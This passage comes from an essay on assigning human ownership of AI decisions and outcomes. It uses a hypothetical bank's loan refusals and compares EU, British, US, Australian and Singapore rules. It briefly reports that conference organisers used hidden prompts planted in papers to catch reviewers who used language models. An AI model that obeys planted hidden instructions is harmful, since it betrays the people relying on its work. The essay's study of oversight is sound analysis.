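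If F1 scores vary as much as they did among Wiles and colleagues' managers, the test would need about 270 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, and about 750 in each for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.03.

A 20-minute review would still only test the decision owner. To test the outcome owner, the researchers would also have to give some participants several months of simulated results with a hidden fault, such as the system's mistake about invoices. They could measure how long someone takes to notice the fault, stop the letters and reopen the affected cases. The results would support splitting the roles if two owners found the fault sooner than one without approving more bad letters. If two owners took as long as one, or each waited for the other to act, the results would count against it.

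## Can a person fairly answer for an output they did not make?

Naming an owner could make people check AI output better and still be unfair to the owner. Joan Tully didn't write the letter refusing the plumber or choose the model, and nobody had told her how the model treats gaps between large invoices. Critics of the practice object that putting her name on the record only settles in advance who will take the blame.

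A person can fairly answer for work they didn't write. An editor, for example, answers for a reporter's article, and few people find that unfair, because the editor can question the reporter, check the facts and refuse to print. Making someone answer for an AI output is harder to defend when they can't do the equivalent. Some appointments fail for that reason, and an organisation can usually identify them beforehand.

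### Blame for nobody, or for the wrong person

Most philosophical accounts set two conditions for holding someone responsible for a harm. The knowledge condition is that the person understood, or should have understood, what was happening and how to prevent it. The control condition is that something the person did, or failed to do, helped bring the harm about.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn undermine both conditions. An engineer can predict what a machine will do if it follows a fixed rule. If the machine keeps adjusting its behaviour to new data, its maker can no longer predict what it will do, and its operator can't fully control it. When it causes harm, nobody had enough knowledge and control to be blamed fairly. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic,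 or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

Some scholars would hold the AI itself responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* reports that critics of this idea see no point in punishing something that can't suffer or bear guilt.

The gap at the bank is narrower than we would expect from Matthias's argument. Nobody could have predicted that the system would refuse this particular plumber, but anyone with lending experience could have predicted that it might misjudge people with irregular pay. The bank could have tested for that on old files. The argument is strong for single outputs but much weaker for types of error. Whoever put the system into use also did so knowing that they couldn't predict its every output.

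The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a different problem, in which people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the water less than five minutes later. Many accounts of the crash focused on pilot error. Elish argues that the automation contributed to the errors because it left pilots with little practice in manual flying and then returned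 control to them at an especially difficult moment.

A person can be at fault and still be a moral crumple zone. In 2018, a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* lists the safety driver, the engineers, Uber's leadership and the regulators who had allowed the tests as candidates for blame. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver's fault made it easier to overlook the others.

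People may also blame the person the system judged. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* warns that explanations can give people a false impression of control over an algorithm. If the bank tells the plumber that it rejected his application because of "irregular income", it may seem that he should have arranged his invoices better, even though the system misread them.

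### The right to decide and the power to decide

An owner can keep the formal right to decide and still lose control of the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They explain that real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

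In their model, a boss has the formal right to choose a project, and a subordinate may know more about the options. If the boss has done her own research, she picks the project she prefers. If she hasn't but the subordinate has, she does best to approve his recommendation, provided their interests are close enough. Let *E* be the probability that the boss is informed and *e* the probability that the subordinate is. The subordinate then has real authority with probability

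(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Tully is in the boss's position here, and the bank's model is in the subordinate's. The system always has a recommendation ready, so *e* is 1. If Tully works through 80 of every 100 files herself, the draft determines the decision on the other 20. If her workload grows until she can work through only 10, the draft determines the decision on 90, although she can still approve, refuse or stop every letter. At the larger lender, an officer with 2.9 seconds for each letter would have full formal authority but practically no real authority.

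This can happen to conscientious people too, because the incentive to check weakens as the recommendations improve, just as it did with the manufacturer's contracts.

Aghion and Tirole also found an advantage in weak oversight, because a subordinate works harder to find good projects when he expects his boss to overrule him less often. The bank gets no such benefit, since its software has no motivation to lose when Tully overrules it. When she approves drafts without reading them, the bank saves only her time.

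Joel Hron, chief technology officer at the information company Thomson Reuters, describes lawyers in the same position. In *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable*, Hron (2026) writes of agentic systems, "Execution shifts to the system. Responsibility still sits with the human."

I don't think giving up real authority is always wrong. A boss who relies on an able deputy can fairly answer for relying on him, because she chose to. At the bank, though, someone above Tully chose to rely on the system and set Tully's workload. If Tully has no say in either decision, she can't fairly answer for them.

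### Sixteen people who work with AI

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces, for about an hour and a half each. All of them had used a decision-support system regularly for at least three months. The researchers asked who issued each decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who suffered if it went wrong. They found that AI played three roles:

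| Role of the AI | Who they interviewed | Who decides | What the workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six doctors, including two radiologists | The worker | Warnings about when the output may be unreliable |
| Arbiter | Five bank employees | The AI | Reasons and alternatives to give to customers, and a way to add missing facts |
| Manager | Five people in scheduling, recruitment, marketing and supply | The AI, unless someone objects | A way to challenge patterns over time |

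The bank employees had the least control over what they answered for. An automated system approved or refused each loan, and they had to tell the customer. One employee said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had seen two friends in very similar situations get opposite decisions and could only tell the customer that he was sorry. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the system had missed these circumstances, but they had few ways to add them to the case.

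Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, where workers remain accountable for outcomes although some or all of the authority to decide has shifted to the AI. These employees couldn't approve, refuse or stop anything, so none of them could be a decision owner, and if their banks recorded them as owners, the record would be false.

Tully seems to be in a better position because she can overrule the draft, which formally makes her AI an assistant. But the AI in effect becomes a manager if she has to write a paragraph each time she overrules a draft and nothing when she agrees. A recruiting director in the study, whose firm also left the final decision to people, said that once a recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

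The study can't show how common any of this is. Each role appeared mostly in one sector, so the doctors may have kept their authority because of how medicine works rather than how anyone set up the AI. The researchers didn't interview customers, designers or the managers who chose the systems. Explaining a refusal to an unhappy customer is also a lighter burden than taking the blame for it in an inquiry.

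A longer field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić offers some support. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog essay, they found that employees had to defend AI decisions they hadn't made. They also found that the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer where employees couldn't keep learning from the people they explained decisions to.

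### Six possible actions, or only one

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when software removes some of their options. The 274 participants watched ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Everyone saw six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

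The support was accurate for nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that each participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated how responsible they felt on a seven-point scale.

Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between groups either. The paper's abstract reports no change in the AI's responsibility, but its detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

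Restricting participants' choices improved accuracy only in the group with a single available action. Participants with two options did no better than those with six. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether the law should require human oversight where a safe design leaves the overseer nothing to contribute.

Participants in the one-action group still formally had a veto, since they could reject the action offered. Across the experiment, people rejected every action offered in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. A veto is worth little if refusing leads to a result as bad as accepting. If Tully halts a batch of letters and the bank has no staff to decide those files by hand, the applicants hear nothing for weeks, and she'll probably learn not to halt the next batch.

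The results also show why a company shouldn't treat an owner's sense of responsibility as proof that the appointment is fair. People felt as responsible with two options as with six. A company could produce the same feeling by offering one sensible option and one absurd one, which Faas and colleagues call a pseudo-choice, but holding someone responsible on that basis would be unreasonable. The participants were novices in a simulation with no real consequences, so trained overseers may react differently.

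MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that AI reduces users' sense of responsibility for decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues found the opposite in their bank-loan studies. The drone experiment suggests that the drop may depend on whether people have any real choice left, which could explain the disagreement.

### Judgments that nobody can defend

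Someone may have full power to refuse an output and still approve it without understanding it. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls the result an "unowned judgment", meaning an evaluation or decision that AI has shaped and that no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind. The paper makes an argument and presents no original data. It starts from the observation that human and AI contributions are often impossible to separate. For example, a person may write every sentence of a report after an AI system has suggested its central idea.

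Ye's main case is peer review. One reviewer reads a paper, forms a view and has a model polish the wording. Another submits model-generated objections and can't explain them when the paper's authors reply. Both used AI, but only the second failed to do the job.

If a model suggests a criticism and the reviewer checks it against the paper, agrees with it and can defend it, Ye accepts the criticism as the reviewer's own. So AI involvement makes it harder to see who owns a judgment, but doesn't by itself prevent anyone from owning it.

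In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had one review track that banned language models and another that allowed limited help from them. The organisers used hidden prompts to detect violations of the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break it. Ye objects that detecting that a model was used doesn't show which parts of the review the reviewer delegated, or whether the reviewer could defend them.

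This standard is more lenient for Tully than Kupor's test of whether an official's reasons came from their own judgement. If the draft gives irregular income as the reason and she has checked that it's correct, she shouldn't have to invent another. But her note would then look the same as one she had copied. An auditor could tell the difference by giving her last week's file without the draft and asking her to explain the refusal. This test is imperfect because people are good at defending conclusions they have already accepted. It works better if some of the files contain a mistake that she ought to find.

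Tully also has to be able to admit where she relied on the system. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting and translation but hid it from colleagues, who might have thought them lazy. If the bank marks Tully down for writing "I relied on the system's income figure", she will stop writing it, and Peter Haas will lose the sentence most likely to help him find the fault.

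### Name one person or govern the whole system?

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG published the responses of 29 AI experts to the statement: "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 72% agreed, 17% disagreed, and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" helps firms and governments avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that treating agents as autonomous decision makers doesn't necessarily make governance fail.

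The article's recommendations include naming an accountable human for every decision. They also include governing "the system, not the agent", so that responsibility extends to the developers, the company that deploys the system and the people who decided what it would be used for. The 72% agreed with the statement about autonomous agents, which doesn't mean they agreed that every decision needs a named person.

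SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two recommendations. Naming a person is much easier than building a well-governed system, and a court, regulator or newspaper will look for the name first.

Naming an owner and governing the system are compatible in principle. In the plumber's case, naming Tully determines who must explain the refusal first, while governing the system determines what the vendor, the data team and the executive who bought the software must also explain. The two would conflict only under the pie model, which Baum and colleagues reject.

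In practice, they can conflict in two ways. First, adding Tully's name to a record takes a minute, while testing the model on old files and negotiating with the vendor takes months, so a company under pressure may only add the name. Second, naming an owner for every output produces approvals without real authority when volume is high. Naming an owner for each class of outputs avoids this, provided the owner can change the limits, the sampling and the conditions for stopping.

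An organisation should therefore establish who controls what before it asks anyone to accept a named role. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* combines a named owner for each agent inside the company with clear contract terms with outside providers for when autonomous behaviour causes harm. A contract can settle who pays, but it can't make Tully aware of a fault the vendor didn't disclose.

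MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* presents "narrative responsibility" as an alternative to searching for a single culprit. This approach traces how a failure actually happened and distributes ownership across teams. It would improve the bank's inquiry in June, which ought to cover more than Tully's desk. If it replaced named owners, however, it could bring back diffusion of responsibility.

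### Agreeing to answer in advance

One proposed answer to the responsibility gap is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, writing about automated warfare, propose that a person "of sufficiently high standing" could accept responsibility for what autonomous devices do. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* compares this to pledges by some self-driving car manufacturers to take responsibility for accidents their vehicles cause.

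Consent can make a person answerable for harm that wasn't their fault. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend can't, even though the guarantor did nothing wrong. In the same way, Haas can agree to explain and repair whatever happens to refused applicants, including harm that nobody could have predicted. The plumber then has someone to ask for an explanation and a remedy. But if Haas did everything he reasonably could, he isn't to blame, because agreeing to answer for harm doesn't make him careless.

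The consent also has to be informed and reasonably free. A chief executive can demand more staff or better tests before accepting responsibility for a lending system, and can walk away from the project. A loan officer who finds her name on a form may not be able to do either. This is probably the best reason for requiring high standing. The person who accepts responsibility should be more senior when the system is more unpredictable.

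Consent therefore justifies the outcome owner's duty to put things right better than it justifies blaming the decision owner. To be fairly blamed, Tully needs actual knowledge and control, whatever she has signed.

### Six conditions for a valid appointment

Vincze (2026), in *Who’s in control of your business?*, describes a human reviewer without the time, training or authority to challenge an AI answer as "accountability theater". Those three requirements are a good start, but they leave out what the reviewer knows, what happens to someone who refuses and who else has to answer. A fuller test has six questions:

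1. *Information.* Does the owner have the evidence behind the output, and has someone told her about the system's known faults?
2. *Competence.* Could she judge a case like this without the AI? Hardoon (2026), in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance*, complains that regulations examine algorithms closely while trusting the humans who oversee them. Some laws do require competence, but the company still has to check that the person has it.
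3. *Time.* Can she examine the output before it takes effect? *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) applies an old result from control theory, that delay weakens control. If an agent acts within a second, nobody can approve each action, and the owner needs limits that the software enforces. This matters most for actions such as deleting a database, where, as Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out, nobody can simply take back a wrong output.
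4. *Power to refuse.* Can she stop the output herself, and does something acceptable happen when she does?
5. *Protection for refusing.* Can she refuse without losing pay, missing a target or having to justify herself more than if she had agreed?
6. *Shared liability upstream.* Do the people who built, bought and configured the system answer for their own part? SmarterArticles describes a Harvard group's proposal to sort AI agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually holds the leash. If only the vendor can correct the model, the vendor holds part of the leash.

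If the answer to any of these questions is no, the person who appointed the owner should be responsible for that failure. This rule is the main reply to the objection about blame. If a manager names an owner without giving her time to read the files, the record should include the manager's name, because that was also a decision. Without this rule, the test could become a formality that the owner signs.

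The test should determine *how much* an owner answers for, because a company might object that no real appointment would fully pass all six questions. Surgeons and pilots answer for their decisions even though they rarely have perfect information or unlimited time. An owner who lacks one piece of information can still answer for whatever she could judge without it.

### Joan Tully's appointment

Suppose that Tully handles 40 refusals a day in March and has 400 minutes for them. Her manager has a target for files cleared, and the vendor's contract excludes liability for wrong recommendations. The results might look like this:

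| Condition | What the bank has arranged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She sees the file, the draft and the lending rules, but nobody has warned her about irregular invoices | Partial |
| Competence | She is a senior credit officer and can decide a loan unaided | Pass |
| Time | Ten minutes for each file | Pass |
| Power to refuse | She can overrule a draft or halt the batch, and colleagues then decide the files by hand | Pass |
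| Protection for refusing | Overruling requires a written reason and slows her down; agreeing requires neither | Fail |
| Shared liability upstream | Haas answers for monitoring, but the vendor answers for nothing | Partial |

On these facts, Tully can fairly answer for how she handled the plumber's file. It contained the invoices, and a senior credit officer can add up a year's income from them without a warning from the vendor, though the missing warning makes her mistake easier to excuse. She can't fairly answer for the pattern across all self-employed applicants, because she had no way of seeing it. Her manager should answer for a target that discouraged her from overruling drafts.

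The result could change even if her appointment stays the same. If the bank raises her workload to 120 refusals a day, she has three minutes and twenty seconds for each. In Lijo's search model, if finding an error takes five minutes on average, her chance of catching one drops from 86% to 49%. The bank should repeat the test whenever her workload, the model or the kind of applicant changes.

The bank can also check whether the officer is using her power to refuse. At 40 files a day, she sees about 800 in a month of 20 working days. If 3% of the drafts contain an error and she catches 86% of those, she should correct or overrule about 21. If she has corrected or overruled none, she is almost certainly either not checking properly or afraid to object. The count is much less useful when the system is very accurate. If only 0.1% of drafts contained errors, even a careful officer would have nothing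 to overrule in about half of all months, so the bank would have to plant some errors to test whether she catches them.

These problems are fairly easy to fix. The bank can require the same short note whether Tully agrees or disagrees, and exclude files she overrules from her manager's target. The contract can require the vendor to report known faults to her and Haas within a few days. Until someone tests the system on irregular invoices, self-employed applicants should go to a credit officer who decides without seeing a draft.

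The same test applies to Haas, but with different evidence. He needs refusal figures for each group of applicants, someone who can interpret them and enough staff to reopen cases, but he doesn't have to read each file. If he has asked for those figures since February and the data team has never supplied them, he has to show the requests, and the head of the data team has to explain the rest.

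## What do laws and regulators require?

None of the rules compared here requires an organisation to name one person as responsible for the decision to use an AI output and another for the outcome. Several require one named person. US federal courts require a lawyer's signature on each filing, British regulators hold a named executive to account for each area of a financial firm, and Australian government policy calls for an owner for each significant use of AI. An EU rule will require two people to check and approve each match made by a facial recognition system, but neither has to deal with the results. California's AB 316 applies to whoever built, changed or used the AI, and doesn't require a named person. A bank that names both a decision owner and an outcome owner does more than any of these rules requires, though a regulator may ask for someone else.

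### The EU: competent overseers, but not until December 2027

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems ("deployers") to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Assessing someone's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so a French lender with a system like the bank's would need somebody in Tully's position.

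Article 14 requires the system's design to let the overseers understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These are a decision owner's powers, but the Act doesn't say how many overseers there should be, so the lender could assign a team. It also doesn't explicitly protect an overseer who misses a target because she keeps refusing outputs.

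Once the system is in use, the duties fall on the deployer as an organisation. The deployer must monitor the system, suspend its use if the system may pose a serious risk, inform the provider and the authorities, and keep the logs for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. If nobody at the French lender reads the refusal figures, the lender may have broken the law, but the Act doesn't identify a person who should have read them.

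Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

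Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match a football fan to a list of banned supporters, and each checker would wrongly confirm one false match in ten. If two people check separately, both will confirm about one false match in a hundred. If the second checker instead sees the first one's answer and goes along with it half the time she would have objected, the figure rises to 5.5 in a hundred. Even with separate checks, the real figure is probably higher than one in a hundred, because a lookalike who fools one person is likely to fool another.

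This is the only rule covered here that assigns two people to every item. Both are decision owners. The rule doesn't require an outcome owner, who would later find out how many fans the stadium wrongly turned away.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used for credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that deployers must meanwhile take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which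 is useful preparation but doesn't assign responsibility to anyone.

### Britain: a named executive and "reasonable steps"

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). A regulator normally has to approve senior managers before they start, and a statement of responsibilities records what each is in charge of.

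Suppose the bank's retail director, Helen Marsh, is the senior manager for lending, and Tully and Haas both work under her. If the bank's refusals break the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FCA can act against Marsh personally. It has to prove that she was responsible for the activity and didn't take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or end the breach. Marsh doesn't have to prove that she took reasonable steps, although people often call them a defence.

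The test combines outcome and process accountability. A breach exposes Marsh to action, but the FCA must then judge how she behaved. If she had the system tested on self-employed applicants in February, read Haas's figures every month and stopped the drafting in June, she has a good answer even though applicants suffered. Her answer is poor if she bought the system because a rival had one and never asked to see any figures. Neither case requires her to have read the plumber's file, so her position is much like that of someone who owns a class of outputs.

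The regime doesn't divide Marsh's job into deciding and answering for results. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that it has no set role for AI either, so firms have to work out who answers for it, and warns that a single AI deployment can involve several senior managers. At the bank, the executives for lending, technology and compliance might each have a part in the same refusals. Unless their statements of responsibilities make clear where each executive's responsibility ends, the problem of many hands recurs at board level.

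Some banks have to name an executive responsible for their models in general. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, expects those that use their own approved models to calculate their capital requirements to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk. That guidance predates the widespread use of generative AI.

Regulators have said clearly who is accountable for AI, but only vaguely what that person must do. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm caused by AI, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*. In January the committee recommended that the FCA explain, by the end of 2026, how much assurance it expects from senior managers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on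 AI in financial services*.

In July the FCA published the Mills Review, a report by Sheldon Mills on AI in retail finance. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, and that Mills found it works well where AI operates in what he calls Operator, Collaborator and Consultant modes. He recommended no new senior role for AI. CMS's *The Mills Review* explains that it is still unclear how "reasonable steps" applies to more autonomous systems.

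The FCA followed on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice in governance and accountability, the treatment of customers, and operational resilience. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

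In November the FCA set out what it expects of financial firms that use AI agents. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. Marsh therefore can't answer a question about the invoices by pointing to the vendor. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing rules require firms to monitor customer outcomes and take remedial action. Haas's job is to do both, but the rules place these duties on the firm.

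I think the vagueness is partly deliberate, since a fixed list of steps would date quickly and managers would treat it as a form to complete. As a result, Marsh won't know whether monthly figures were enough until the regulator investigates a bank that relied on them. FD Capital, a recruitment firm for finance executives, notes that no enforcement case has yet set a precedent for AI. The regime may also become lighter, since the government wants to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability, according to *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*.

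### US banks: the model owner disappears

In 2011, US bank supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that described something close to separate owners and stayed in place for fifteen years. It distinguished a model's developers, owners and users from its independent validators. The model owner was accountable for how the bank used the model and how well it performed. Control staff had the authority to restrict its use.

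The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not include the role of model owner. It describes good governance as setting out the "individual(s) responsible for key activities", from developing a model to validating and monitoring it. Users contribute feedback and need to understand the model's limits, but the guidance doesn't assign them final accountability. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

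The agencies still expect an independent check, which they call "effective challenge". The people who carry it out need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. They normally validate a model before its first use. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete. Afterwards, the bank compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes.

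A bank that follows this advice will separate the people who build a model from those who check it. This is the old principle of segregation of duties, but it doesn't settle who answers to a customer. A validator might show that a model predicts defaults well across all borrowers while nobody checks whether it wrongly refuses loans to plumbers.

The guidance isn't enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving.

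Suppose a US bank with $50 billion in assets uses a statistical model to score loan applicants and a language model to draft the refusals. The guidance covers the scoring model, which needs an independent check, but not the language model, although a mistake by either could deprive the same applicant of a loan. The agencies leave the bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls the language model needs. The bank can keep the title of model owner and extend it to both systems, and a bank that already has such owners would be unwise to drop them.

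### Australia and Singapore: owners for uses, people at checkpoints

Australia's federal government comes closer to class ownership. Version 2.0 of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies to most federal agencies. Each agency must have one or more accountable officials, who are responsible for carrying out the policy across the agency. Each use of AI that meets the policy's risk criteria also needs an accountable use case owner. The policy phases in its requirements for individual uses, so not every older system will have an owner yet.

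For example, an agency that uses AI to decide which benefit claims need a closer look could have its chief information officer as the accountable official and its head of claims as the owner of that use. If the system keeps picking out claimants who have recently moved house, the head of claims has to deal with it. If the agency had no proper assessment, the chief information officer has to explain why, but doesn't automatically answer for every system.

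Neither title separates responsibility for the decision from responsibility for its results. The government's guidance on impact assessments is the official text closest to the two-owner principle. Agencies are to identify who is responsible for using the AI's insights and decisions, who monitors the system's performance and who governs its data. The guidance only recommends that, where feasible, one person shouldn't hold all three roles, so the head of claims could still both use the AI's results and monitor its performance. Monitoring performance is also a narrower job than putting things right for people the system has harmed.

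Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends dividing responsibilities within an organisation among the leaders who set an agent's goals and limits, the teams that build and run it, those who secure it, and its users. Contracts with outside suppliers should also set out who is responsible for what. The organisation should choose checkpoints at which a person must approve actions such as making a payment or deleting data, and test whether automation bias is undermining these approvals.

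The framework is weak on naming an owner. Each agent should have its own identity, but the organisation can tie that identity to a department or a supervising agent instead of a person.

### The lawyer who signs

The clearest example of a decision owner in law is the lawyer who signs a court filing. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates generative AI, requires at least one lawyer to sign every filing, or the party personally if they have no lawyer. By presenting the document to the court, the lawyer certifies, after an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have or are likely to have support. This applies whether a colleague, a trainee or a language model wrote the text.

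*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) shows what can happen when one lawyer signs another's work without checking it. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and it invented six court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, but Schwartz and LoDuca stood by the filing for weeks. The judge accepted that using a reliable AI tool is not improper, but imposed a single $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm, with each liable for the full amount.

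The rule's standard for lawyers is much like the one the bank should apply to Tully. The committee that drafted the rule advises courts to avoid hindsight and consider what was reasonable for the lawyer to believe when submitting the document. Losing the case doesn't mean the lawyer broke the rule, and a false citation can break it even if the judge spots the error before it does any harm. A lawyer who learns after signing that a case is invented may not keep relying on it.

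Holding the lawyer who signs accountable seems fair because the lawyer can look up every cited case, is trained to read it, and can decline to sign. A loan officer with three minutes per file may have none of these advantages.

### Naming someone doesn't decide who pays

Lawyers who sign filings face the penalty themselves, along with their firm. Under most of the other rules, the person in charge and the party that pays are different. A deployer that breaches Article 26 of the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (the lower of the two for small companies). The Act sets no fine for the employee the deployer put in charge of oversight. In Britain, the FCA can fine Helen Marsh or ban her from senior posts, and its rules forbid the bank to pay her fine. The plumber can't use the regime to claim compensation from her, so he has to pursue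 the bank.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, deals only with liability. If someone sues over harm that AI allegedly caused, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame someone else's carelessness.

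Suppose the plumber lived in Fresno and sued a Californian lender. The lender could argue that his income really was too low, or that he would have lost the building contract even with a van. It couldn't argue that its language model had acted autonomously in treating gaps between invoices as months without pay. That defence is unavailable whether the lender had named two owners, one or none.

The lender's lawyers might then advise it to name nobody, because a record showing that Haas had known about the invoices since March would be excellent evidence for the plumber. This is a real drawback of naming owners, and I doubt companies will ignore it. But the record can also help the lender. For instance, it could show that the lender tested the system on irregular incomes and found nothing wrong, which bears on whether the lender could have foreseen the harm. Without a record, the lender would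 have to rely on what its staff remember, and it still couldn't blame the AI for acting autonomously.

Under product liability law, it hardly matters who was named as an owner. The EU's revised directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI systems. A manufacturer may have to pay for injury or property damage caused by a defect even if no employee was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan.

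### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must be named, when and for what | Separates deciding from results? | Who can face a penalty or have to pay? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | One or more competent people, to oversee a high-risk system in use | Partly: people oversee, the organisation monitors | The organisation | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
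| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two people, to verify each biometric match before anyone acts on it | No: both approve | The organisation | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| British senior managers regime | A named executive for each area, normally approved before starting | No | The executive and the firm | In force; reform planned |
| US model-risk guidance | Individuals for development, validation and monitoring; no fixed number | Separates building from checking | Nobody, for departing from the guidance alone | Current, but not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI |
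| Australian government policy | Accountable officials for each agency; an owner for each use that meets the criteria | Recommended in guidance, not required | No fines under the policy | In force; duties for individual uses are being phased in |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | No fixed number; people who approve actions at chosen checkpoints | Divides tasks among teams | Nobody, under the framework itself | Voluntary |
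| California's AB 316 | Nobody | No | Any defendant found liable who developed, modified or used the AI | In force |
| US Rule 11 | One signing lawyer, for each filing | Covers the decision to file, not the result of the case | The lawyer, and normally the firm too | In force |

An organisation subject to several of these rules can use the same set of owners for all of them. The bank could list Marsh above Tully and Haas on the same entry and state what each of them can stop. If it began using facial recognition to identify people in its French branches, it would have to add a second checker for each match, and Haas would still have to count the customers both checkers got wrong.

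## How do companies assign and record ownership?

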